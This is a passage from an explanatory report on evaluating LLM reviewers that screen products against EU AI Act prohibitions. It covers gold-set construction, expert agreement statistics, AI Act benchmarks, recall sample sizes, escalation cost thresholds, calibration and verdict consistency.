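Published results can narrow the choice of design, but they are based on other companies' rules and often on other kinds of text. Before relying on a reviewer model, a company needs to test it on a gold set, a collection of submissions that experts have labelled with the correct verdict. Comparing the model's verdicts with the labels gives its recall and the number of permitted products it wrongly flags.

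### Choosing the cases

Past submissions make the best test cases because real applicants describe their products vaguely and leave out facts. Each case should include only what the reviewer had at the time. If the file still contains a lawyer's later note that the product records audio, the test is too easy. The old verdict shouldn't be used as the correct answer, since the policy may have changed or the reviewer may have approved a violation by mistake.

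A random sample of past submissions would contain hardly any violations, about five in 500 if the base rate is 1%. The company should add every prohibited product it knows of to the test set and, if there are still too few, have experts write realistic examples.

The permitted cases should include plenty of near misses. A reviewer that rejected anything mentioning emotions would do well on a set of emotion detectors and scheduling tools, but would fail on the call-centre tool that scores only transcripts. One way to find new near misses is to have two models translate the same clause into formal rules, then look for products that the two sets of rules classify differently. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) gives an example in which the rules from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ on Article 5(1)(g). The clause bans sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer traits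 such as race, politics or sexual orientation, but exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The test set could therefore pair a tool that labels a licensed photo collection by race, so that developers can check its balance, with one that labels people entering a shop. Differences between the models' rules only identify cases worth including, and experts still have to decide whether each product is permitted.

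Some test cases should omit a decisive fact, so that the correct verdict is to escalate. Without such cases, the test would reward guessing.

The company also has to keep the final test cases separate from those it uses to improve the instructions. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, an expert labelled 120 records of an agent's work, and the developers compared the labels with GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts to refine their model judge. This is a sensible use of labelled cases, but those 120 can no longer show how accurate the refined judge is. In a separate comparison on 720 records, two configurations of the judge agreed 92.22% of the time. *CXBench* warns that this figure measures consistency, not accuracy, since both configurations can make the same mistake.

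The final cases are worth keeping for later tests, because a new underlying model can change the verdicts. Tao and colleagues show a compliance chatbot that answered the same prompt incorrectly with GPT-4o and correctly with GPT-5. The next change of model could just as easily turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.

### Several experts for each case

People with legal training should label the test cases, since Schnitzer and colleagues saw employees without it misclassify their own systems. Engineers can still confirm the technical facts. At least three experts should label each case independently and without seeing the model's output, which might influence them.

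Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, describe a testing procedure that a company could copy. Their tool reads a system's documentation, classifies the system under the AI Act and drafts requirements for it. Three of the researchers first tried a written rating guideline on ten items and revised it where someone had misread it. Specialists in AI ethics then used the guideline to rate the tool's results. The worked examples came from outside the test sample, raters had to comment on every low rating, and nobody changed their ratings afterwards to match the others.

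Leaving the first ratings alone matters because they show how far experts agree before anyone persuades anyone. The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure of this when most cases are permitted. Suppose two experts each label 5 of 100 products as prohibited, but only 2 of these are the same products. They agree on 94 cases, nearly all of them easy approvals, and disagree on most of the products that either considered prohibited. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

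α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

The two experts disagree on 6% of cases (the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ). Shuffling the same labels at random would produce disagreement on about 9.5% (*D*ₑ), so alpha is only about 0.37.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had five experts check 15 facts that a tool had extracted about two systems. The experts judged the facts correct in 62 of 72 answers, and a majority accepted each fact. Alpha, a measure of agreement between the experts, was −0.03, which means that those who objected did not object to the same facts.

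A low alpha is a reason to find out why the experts disagree. If a fact is missing, someone can supply it or change the label to "escalate". If the experts read a clause differently, the policy needs a clearer definition. Some disagreement will remain. One of the two systems was a tool that outlines organs in medical scans and also predicts body statistics. Three experts considered it high-risk, one considered it prohibited and one could not tell. A majority vote would label it "allow" and count an escalation as an error, even though one expert thought the law banned it. For a product reviewer, "escalate" is the better label here.

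A company can also compare the model's score with how often the experts agree with each other. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) tested AI agents on administrative tasks in healthcare and used GPT-5.4 to judge some of the results. Human reviewers agreed with each other on 93.3% of 60 tasks, and the model agreed with 93.3% of their 120 judgements. A company that required 99% agreement from a model on such tasks would be asking for more than the human reviewers achieved.

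### AIReg-Bench

*AIReg-Bench*, by Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough comparison of models with legal experts on the AI Act. It uses 120 excerpts from the technical documentation of fictional AI systems. Companies rarely publish such documents, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write them. The model first generated descriptions of systems for eight uses, such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and dispatching emergency services. For each use, it then produced a plan for how a system might comply with or breach one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote documentation to fit the plan. The researchers aimed for a third of the excerpts to show compliance and the rest to contain subtle violations.

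The labels came from six people with legal training, ranging from law students to qualified lawyers, and not from the plans. All six attended a training session on the Act, and three of them read each excerpt. They scored the probability that the system complied with the article from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and gave reasons. They also rated how realistic the documents were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

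Agreement on the compliance scores had an alpha of 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one who scored well below the others and one who scored well above. Excluding them would have raised alpha to 0.786, but the researchers kept both annotators' scores because they did not want to choose exclusions after seeing the results. A company should also decide before labelling starts when it will discard an expert's labels. The experts also disagreed about individual documents. Three experts scored one credit-scoring system's risk management 1, 5 and 5.

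Ten models then did the same task with nearly the same instructions. They received the text of the relevant article but, unlike the experts, could not look anything up. The researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three experts' scores, using a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)² *O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)² *E*ᵢⱼ

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of documents that the model scored *i* and the median expert scored *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Because the formula squares the difference, an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one.

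| | Weighted kappa | Same as median expert | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
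| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 of the 120 documents. Its kappa of 0.863 does not show that it was more reliable than the experts, whose alpha was 0.651, because alpha measures agreement between individual experts, while the kappa measures the model's agreement with their median, which smooths out individual quirks. A fairer test sets aside one expert and checks whether the model's scores are closer than that expert's to the remaining experts' scores. On 60 documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this test against all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none.

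Including the article of law in GPT-4o's prompt raised its kappa from 0.654 to 0.775. Specialised legal training did not make up for a weaker model. The better of two open models trained on legal texts scored 0.596, below every general model in the table.

AIReg-Bench's main limitation for prohibited-use screening is that it contains no prohibited systems. The instructions for inventing systems ruled out anything that violated Article 5 or used biometrics. The scores therefore measure whether a model can judge how well a lawful kind of product meets requirements such as keeping adequate logs, rather than whether it can recognise a prohibited one. The researchers also told GPT-4.1 mini not to create violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the documents. Product reviewers often face those problems, so the same models would probably do worse on real submissions.

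### Lenient models and harsh prompts

Compared with the median expert, o3 mini scored 54.2% of the documents too high for compliance and only 1.7% too low. In product screening, a model with that tendency would miss violations. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini were also much too lenient, even though Marino and colleagues had worded the prompt to discourage models from simply agreeing with the document.

However, five of the ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were stricter than the experts, giving lower scores on average. A company therefore can't assume that its model is lenient and correct for that before testing it. It has to count missed violations and wrongly flagged products separately, because the two kinds of error can offset each other in an average.

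When the researchers told GPT-4o to score more strictly, its average score moved closer to the experts', but its individual scores became less accurate. They changed the prompt from asking for "rigorous but fair" scores to asking for "harsh but fair" ones. GPT-4o's average score had been 0.46 points above the experts', and the harsh prompt reduced the gap to 0.13. But its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722, and its average error grew from 0.56 to 0.64 points. The correlation between the model's ranking of the documents and the experts' ranking also fell, from 0.842 to 0.791. The ranking would have stayed about the same if the prompt had only lowered every score by a similar amount, so the prompt seems to have also made the model find fault where it shouldn't have.

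It may be easier to correct a lenient reviewer by keeping the neutral prompt and moving the threshold. A company could allow only products that score 5 and escalate those that score 4. People would review more permitted products, but the model's ranking would not change. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, offers some indirect support, because replacing the model judge with a stricter or more lenient one changed the average scores of the graded systems but not their order.

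*BenGER* also gives a reason to vary who wrote the test cases. On pass-or-fail grades, the judge's agreement with human graders (kappa) was 0.60 on 30 solutions written by people and 0.40 on 15 written by language models. These samples are too small to establish that the difference is real, but many applicants now draft their forms with a language model, so a gold set needs some forms written that way.

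### Evidence on 2026 models

All ten models in AIReg-Bench date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors are probably better at the task. The results for 2026 models come from related tasks. In May 2026, EQS Group's *EQS AI Benchmark Volume 2* scored GPT-5.4 at 87.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 87.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 86.1%. EQS, which sells compliance software, built the 120-task test with a German association of compliance managers. The tasks cover compliance work in general, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models judge whether a product is prohibited.

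Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues used newer models. GPT-6 Astra drafted requirements for the medical imaging tool and a hiring tool, and Claude Opus 5.5 rated 37 of them under the same guideline as the experts. Claude agreed with the expert majority on whether the requirement was correct and complete for all 37. But the majority had approved nearly all of them, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed almost as often. The result is therefore no evidence that Claude can find a faulty requirement.

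*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a competition for AI assistants that the German company regenold ran in the summer of 2026. Five specialised assistants and three general systems received 110 open questions about the AI Act, and GPT-5.4 checked each answer against up to five criteria for correctness. One question concerned a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts a licensed AI system and puts it into service under its own brand. A complete answer had to identify the articles that determine the system's risk level and the contractor's duties.

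GPT-5.5 with a basic search of the Act met every criterion on 89.4% of questions. The best specialised assistant, from Ansvar AI, did so on 90.3%, and the weakest on 62.7%. Pharos Labs came first overall with 89.1%, because the overall score also rewarded brevity, speed and precise references. On correctness alone, the specialised products had almost no advantage over a general model with access to the text.

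In a harder version, the question followed a long conversation, the user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations, and only the second answer counted. GPT-5.5 with the basic search barely changed, at 89.1%, while GPT-5.5 with web search fell from 89.1% to 84.8%. Two of the weaker systems improved, apparently because the objection made them reconsider poor answers. The objection contained no argument, and an applicant facing a launch deadline would probably press harder.

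The most frequent "errors" show that an answer key can itself be wrong. One question was whether a system counts as high-risk if it only structures or deduplicates information for a use on the Act's high-risk list. The key required a plain "no", and the judge rejected "not necessarily". Systems failed this criterion in 45 of 48 judgements. But according to a sample conversation in the benchmark, the exception for narrow procedural tasks does not apply if the system profiles people. "Not necessarily" is therefore arguably the better answer, and Virgolin and colleagues concede that the criterion may reflect the annotator's preference. If a gold set for products had a key like this, reviewers would be marked wrong for escalating a case in which the decisive fact was missing.

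The competition does not measure whether a system can read a submission, find the relevant facts and reach a verdict. It also does not detect false statements added to an otherwise correct answer, or check whether the passages a system retrieved support what it wrote. One author wrote the questions and criteria and another reviewed them, so there is no measure of how often experts agree. The questions do not cover the 2026 amendments, including the two new prohibitions.

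### A benchmark with prohibited systems

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) contains 339 short scenarios that describe a system's intended use, type, input data, field and supplier or user. Of these, 70 describe prohibited systems, 86 high-risk, 84 limited-risk (mainly subject to transparency duties) and 99 minimal-risk. The researchers tested one small model, Mistral Small 3.2, giving it articles retrieved from the Act and requiring a one-word answer.

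| | Scenarios | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Limited-risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Minimal-risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

The model recognised only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios, and the other figures imply that it called at least 50 of them limited-risk. Davvetas and colleagues attribute this to the Act, which defines prohibited and high-risk systems in detail but leaves the lower levels vague. The prompt's instruction to consider privacy, possible misuse and civil liberties may also have contributed, since it could make any system look riskier. Confusing the two lowest levels does no harm under a prohibited-use policy because both are permitted. The figures for the prohibited class are the ones that matter, and the researchers present them as a demonstration of the dataset, not a full evaluation of the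 model.

### When the generator sets the label

No panel of experts assigned the labels that those figures depend on. The researchers turned the Act into flowcharts by hand and then wrote a prompt for each risk level. For prohibited systems, they prompted the model gpt-oss-120b to write scenarios that "explicitly violate" Article 5, and everything it produced from that prompt was labeled "prohibited". The researchers made some qualitative checks and call for validation by legal experts.

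If the generator writes a scenario that doesn't fit the intended category, the label is wrong, and a reviewer that classifies the scenario correctly is marked wrong. Some labels in the dataset may have this problem. One scenario involves "barely perceptible visual prompts" that encourage people to upgrade a subscription. Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts might be too brief to influence anyone, while Article 5 requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. Another scenario involves a system that manipulates social media posts to influence voters, which the researchers think could be either high-risk or prohibited. If 5 of the 70 prohibited labels were wrong, a perfect reviewer would appear to have a recall of 93%.

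The definition of the limited-risk class is also doubtful, because the researchers based it on Articles 50 and 10, and Article 10 sets out data duties for high-risk systems. A mistake like this affects every scenario the prompt produced, so generating more scenarios would not average it out.

Scenarios written to illustrate a violation also tend to make it obvious. One prohibited example is a "subconscious influence engine" that uses hidden audio to nudge shoppers "without their conscious awareness". A real applicant would call it in-store audio marketing. The model that generates the scenarios and the model that reviews them may also have learned the same textbook examples from similar training data. The test would then partly measure whether the two models share a stereotype of a banned product. Obvious scenarios raise the reviewer's measured accuracy while wrong labels lower it, and nobody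 can tell which effect is larger without relabelling the scenarios.

Synthetic cases can fill gaps in a gold set if experts label them without knowing what the generator was supposed to produce, as Marino and colleagues' annotators did. Comparing the experts' labels with the intended ones then shows how far the generator can be trusted. Experts should also rewrite the descriptions in the words an applicant would use.

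### From benchmark to queue

Even if every label were right, the precision of 0.86 would not carry over to a company's queue, because 21% of the scenarios are prohibited. The published figures are enough to estimate precision at a lower base rate. With a recall of 0.89, the model caught about 62.3 of the 70 prohibited scenarios (the fraction comes from rounding). Since 86% of flagged scenarios were prohibited, it flagged about 72.4 in total (62.3 / 0.86), of which about 10.1 were permitted. The model therefore wrongly flagged about 3.8% of the 269 permitted scenarios.

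A queue of 10,000 submissions, 1% of them prohibited, would then look like this:

| | In fact prohibited | In fact permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 89 | 373 | 462 |
| Allowed | 11 | 9,527 | 9,538 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision falls to 89 / 462, or about 19%, although the model is as good as before. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged products. If the company escalates all 462, its staff examine less than 5% of the queue and find a violation in about one in five cases, which is a reasonable use of their time. If the system rejects them automatically, it wrongly turns away 373 applicants. In both cases, the model misses 11 prohibited products, which go on sale.

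The estimate is rough because it rests on a small number of scenarios. Ten wrongly flagged out of 269 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 7%, and that uncertainty alone would put precision between roughly 12% and 31%. The rate also depends on the mix of permitted products. High-risk systems probably resemble prohibited ones more than spam filters do, so a company that mostly receives simple tools might see fewer false alarms. To estimate precision for its own queue, a company should measure the rate of wrongful flags on a random sample of permitted submissions and separately count the near misses it added on purpose.

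### How many prohibited cases are enough

Measuring recall requires a separate sample made up entirely of prohibited products. A perfect score on ten products proves little, because a reviewer that misses 10% of violations would still catch all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, a company needs 59 prohibited cases, and the reviewer has to catch every one. If recall were 95%, the chance of catching all *n* cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 59 cases (4.8%, compared with 5.1% at 58). A lower recall would make a perfect score less likely. If the reviewer misses a case, the company needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

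| Recall to be shown | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Before running the test, the company has to choose the sample size and the number of misses it will accept. If it adds cases after each miss until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

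The same arithmetic applies to checks on a model judge. In the regenold competition, a human reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4 on all 50 judgements in a sample. Even if those 50 had been a simple random sample, the true rate of disagreement could have been almost 6%. The 40 examples used to check the judge in the Custom GPT study left even more uncertainty.

At a base rate of 1%, a company would have to label about 5,900 past submissions to find 59 prohibited ones, so most gold sets will include cases from other sources. The calculation also assumes that the cases resemble violations in the submissions the reviewer will screen, and that they are independent of each other. Five runs of one case therefore don't count as five cases, and neither do five versions of the call-centre tool that differ only in product name.

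A model can also score well overall and still be unable to apply a particular clause. If 55 of the 59 cases are emotion detectors, a perfect score is almost no evidence that the model can recognize social scoring. Testing each of the ten practices in Article 5 to the same standard would take 590 prohibited cases, more than most companies could collect. A company could accept the weaker standard of 29 cases for some clauses. For clauses with fewer cases than that, it could let the model reject or escalate products but require a person to approve any product that the clause might cover.

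## Deciding borderline cases

Even a reviewer model that passes its tests will be unable to clearly allow or reject some products. Labeling them all "unclear" and sending them to people wastes experts' time, because a lawyer may get a case that needs a missing technical fact, or an engineer may get one that depends on what a vague word in a statute means.

### Five reasons for doubt

| Reason | Example | What settles it |
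|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | The form omits whether the call-centre tool receives audio | A question to the applicant, then escalation |
| A term is vague | Article 5 bans "subliminal" techniques | A lawyer's interpretation, in writing |
| An exception may apply | A stress monitor for people who handle chemicals | Proof from the applicant, which an expert checks |
| The policy is silent | A tool predicts from voices who will resign | A decision by the policy's owner on whether to add a rule |
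| Experts disagree | One lawyer would ban a product that two would allow | A ruling by one named person, with the dissent on file |

A case can have several of these problems at once. Reviewers should deal with missing facts first, since a new fact may make an argument about wording irrelevant. Claimed exceptions need their own label because the applicant has to prove them. If the applicant doesn't provide proof, the reviewer applies the ordinary rule and rejects the product.

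In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had content moderation models make part of this distinction by answering "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Cases with weak evidence went to senior reviewers, while gaps in the definitions prompted an update to the guidelines. On a set of 1,500 videos, the models gave an inconclusive answer in fewer than 5% of cases, although 10% to 20% of their verdicts were wrong. Labels like these help to route the cases a model marks as inconclusive, but most of the errors were not marked this way.

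### A vague term: "barely perceptible" prompts

A vague term can leave a case in doubt. For example, the benchmark by Davvetas and colleagues labels "barely perceptible visual prompts" for subscription upgrades as prohibited, presumably under Article 5(1)(a). That clause bans subliminal techniques that work beyond a person's consciousness, materially distort behaviour, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

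The Act sets no clear boundary for "subliminal". In this case, a prompt that flashes by faster fits the word better but is less likely to influence anyone. A slower prompt may be more effective, but some users will consciously see it. A reviewer model asked whether the system is subliminal will still give an answer, and that answer may change if the applicant replaces "barely perceptible" with "unobtrusive".

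The reviewer can replace much of that question with measurements: how long each prompt stays on screen, what share of test users notice it, whether users who receive the prompts upgrade more often than others, and what an upgrade costs. Suppose 3% of test users notice the prompts, the prompts raise the monthly upgrade rate from 2% to 3%, and an upgrade costs €4 a month and takes one click to cancel. The technique looks subliminal on any sensible reading, and it changes behaviour.

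The remaining doubt is whether the product causes "significant harm". A €4 subscription probably does not, so Article 5 probably does not ban the product. Anthropic's clause on subliminal techniques has no harm requirement, so the same product would probably violate it. Article 5 could also ban the product if its prompts sold €3,000 contracts to people in debt. A person still has to decide how much harm is significant, but that question is narrower than whether the product is "subliminal", and the answer will apply to later cases.

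### When a human review is worth its cost

Once the facts are in, the reviewer can compare what each verdict is likely to cost. Let *p* be the probability that the product violates the policy, *M* the cost of a missed violation, *F* the cost of a wrongful rejection and *H* the cost of a human review, which for now always reaches the right answer. The expected costs are:

- allow: *pM*
- reject: (1 − *p*)*F*
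- escalate: *H*

Allowing a product costs less than reviewing it when *pM* < *H*, or when *p* is below *H*/*M*. Rejecting it costs less than reviewing it when (1 − *p*)*F* < *H*, or when *p* is above 1 − *H*/*F*. The company should escalate the product for review when *p* is between these limits.

Suppose a missed violation costs $200,000, a wrongful rejection $5,000 and a review $200. If reviewers always decide correctly, review has the lowest expected cost when the probability of a violation is between 200/200,000 = 0.001 and 1 − 200/5,000 = 0.96.

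| Probability of a violation | Cost of allowing | Cost of rejecting | Cost of review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | $100 | $4,998 | $200 | Allow |
| 0.01 | $2,000 | $4,950 | $200 | Escalate |
| 0.50 | $100,000 | $2,500 | $200 | Escalate |
| 0.98 | $196,000 | $100 | $200 | Reject |

A product that is 99% likely to be permitted still goes to a person, because a 1% chance of losing $200,000 is an expected loss of $2,000, ten times the cost of a review. Review is worthwhile at some probabilities unless it costs more than *MF*/(*M* + *F*), or about $4,900 with these figures. The least certain input is usually *M*, which has to cover fines, harm to users and the cost of withdrawing a product. A company should set *M* separately for each clause of its policy, since missing a social scoring system is worse than missing a chatbot that helps with homework.

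*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for tasks with only one cost of error. It also proves that a consistent bias in the model's estimates raises the expected cost. In the example above, a model that reports 0.0005 when the true probability is 0.01 would cause a $200 review to be skipped, at an expected loss of $2,000.

A program should apply the escalation limits. Putting the penalties in the prompt and letting the model decide when to escalate would be simpler, but models often chose wrongly in experiments. A summary in the prompt stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be. When told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, models should have escalated whenever their accuracy was below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without the penalty information, 63.9% with it, and 78.8% when it could also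 reason at length. GPT-5-mini rose from 64.7% to 87.1% with both. Newer models may do better, but a program that compares the likely accuracy with the limit avoids these mistakes.

### Why 0.001 is too fine a limit

The upper limit is practical to test. If experts check 74 automatic rejections and find no mistakes, they can say with 95% confidence that at least 96% of automatic rejections are correct. To show with the same confidence that at most 0.1% of automatically allowed products are violations, they would have to check 2,995 products and find no violations, by the calculation used earlier for recall. At $200 each, those checks would cost about $600,000. If the experts found one violation, they would need about 4,700 checks in total. A new model or policy would require another sample.

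The hypothetical reviewer from the first section, which catches 90% of violations, would fail this test. Of the 933 products it allowed, 2 (0.21%) were prohibited. At the costs above, the two violations cost $400,000, while having people review all 933 would cost $186,600. Some of those products may individually have been below the limit, but the company would need a score precise enough to identify them.

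The confidence scores that models state in words are much too coarse to distinguish between small risks. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, collected 10,705 answers from a small model, Gemma 2 2B, mostly to reading comprehension questions. When the model stated its confidence along with each answer, it used only 8 distinct values. When it was asked to grade the answer in a separate call, it used 13. If a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a risk of 1 in 100 receive the same score, no threshold can separate them.

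Those coarse scores still looked well calibrated. When a model is well calibrated, its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.07 for both kinds of stated score. But a model that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, would have no gap, and its scores would be useless for choosing which answers to check. A useful score also needs resolution, meaning that right and wrong answers receive different scores.

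Alves and Vermeersch separated correct from incorrect answers better by training a small classifier on the model's internal state, which requires access to that state. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepted 76% of all correct answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were correct, which is still well below 99.9%. Filtering by the model's stated confidence accepted almost every answer, and only 82% of the accepted answers were correct.

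A company can set an uncertainty threshold from cases that people have labelled, without trusting the model's scores as probabilities. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) chooses the threshold so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the model's verdicts stays below a chosen level. When the model is too uncertain, it searches the web for evidence, and it passes the case to a person only if it remains uncertain. To screen products, the company would need a separate bound on missed violations, because a low overall error rate is easy to reach when few products are prohibited.

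Guarantees of this kind also fail if related cases are treated as independent. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests a simple certificate that approved 98% automation and was supposed to exceed its error budget at most 5% of the time. When the researchers resampled whole tasks, each with its related cases, the certificate exceeded the budget 17.5% of the time. The same problem would arise in product screening if ten versions of one firm's product were counted as ten independent cases.

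A company should therefore not let a model's probability alone approve products under clauses where a miss is expensive. It can still clear a product automatically when solid evidence rules out an element of each prohibition. If *M* is $10,000 and a review still costs $200, the limit rises to 0.02, and 149 clean checks would support it.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

The best evidence on calibration comes from content moderation, mostly with older or smaller models. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six open-weight models judge about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six models were overconfident. Rescaling each model's scores with a single number, fitted on labelled cases, cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdicts or the ranking of cases by confidence.

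That ranking determines how much human review helps. Hu simulated handing the less confident half of each model's verdicts to people by removing them. The error rate on the remaining half fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from about 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B. OLMo had the smallest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking, yet it missed 54% of harmful texts. Its confidence was fairly accurate on harmless texts but far too high on harmful ones. Averaging over all cases would also hide this problem in a product queue, because nearly all the products are permitted.

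A model's average confidence can also match its accuracy even when its confidence is wrong for particular types of case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how readily they escalated cases. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for particular types of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. A company therefore has to check calibration separately for each clause of its policy.

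Decision models, a recent kind of model, return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two of them in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. When Jev, the stronger model, was at least 0.8 confident, it was right on 94.3% of Bluesky posts but only 67.6% of Reddit comments. The Reddit task, which required naming the exact community rule broken or finding no violation, is closer to product review. The other model, Laya, reached 0.8 confidence on only 4.4% of the Reddit comments and was right on 56% of those.

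Combining several signals can work better than relying on one. Bachar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a moderation verdict was right, using the probabilities of the possible answers, the stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" labels. On a set of English texts, escalating GPT-4o mini's verdicts by the best single signal cost $132, slightly more than the $127 for trusting every verdict. The combined predictor cut the cost to $38 and escalated 148 cases instead of 331. Its results on videos were mixed, with no gain for some models. The researchers set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, whereas the example above sets it at 0.1% of the cost of a missed violation, so their thresholds would send far too few products to review.

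### Whether scores and verdicts are consistent

A threshold also works only if the same submission gets about the same score each time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare the same pairs of chatbot answers ten times, using the setting that should remove randomness. Verdicts flipped between runs at rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable model. Most verdicts never changed, but on the comparisons where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict did change, it flipped about 40% of the time. Borderline products would probably show the same pattern, so an applicant could get a different result just by submitting again.

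A model's scores can conflict with its own direct comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The two methods conflicted in 23.3% of cases, for instance when the lower-scored answer won the comparison. Scoring out of 100 and averaging over the probabilities of all possible scores reduced this to 14.9%. A company that uses scores should therefore avoid five-point scales, which give quite different products the same number.

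A model can give the same verdict on every run and still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models in *Reliability without Validity*. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts on every run but strongly favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt. The order of options also matters in moderation. When Hu swapped which letter stood for "flag" and which for "do not flag", two of four models switched between flagging too much and flagging too little on some benchmarks. A product reviewer should run doubtful cases with the options in both orders and escalate if the verdict changes.

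### When no rule fits

Language models often choose a wrong answer when none of the available answers is right. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this on excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cited a case, and the model had to choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the citation supported, or "none". In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the right answer. Six text-generating models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. The most cautious decision model did so in 30%, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the items that included the correct holding.

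A reviewer model has a similar task when the policy does not mention a product, and it will probably pick the nearest clause. Demir ran the text-generating models at their lowest reasoning settings, so more reasoning might reduce the problem.

A confidence threshold would catch few of the cases in which models give a definite verdict when their instructions call for an undecided one. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines 28 such cases from a panel of models. The panel's average confidence in them was 0.90, compared with 0.93 when a definite verdict was correct, so any threshold that removed most of the errors would also have removed many correct verdicts. It is safer to have the model first answer, as a separate question, whether any clause covers the product's function, and quote the relevant words.

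Demir also found that accepting the best text-generating model's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations. This left more cases for people to review.

### Whether disagreement predicts error

When models disagree about a product, that is a good reason to escalate it, but their agreement is only a weak reason to approve it because models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

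The vote was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%. Escalating whenever any model dissented would have caught about nine in ten of the vote's errors. It would also have escalated many questions the vote got right, since 15 models rarely agree on everything, so a company would need to measure how many extra reviews each additional model causes.

Models from different companies share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong on HELM, a collection of general benchmarks, they give the same answer about 60% of the time. The figure is slightly higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. When the verdict is yes or no, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

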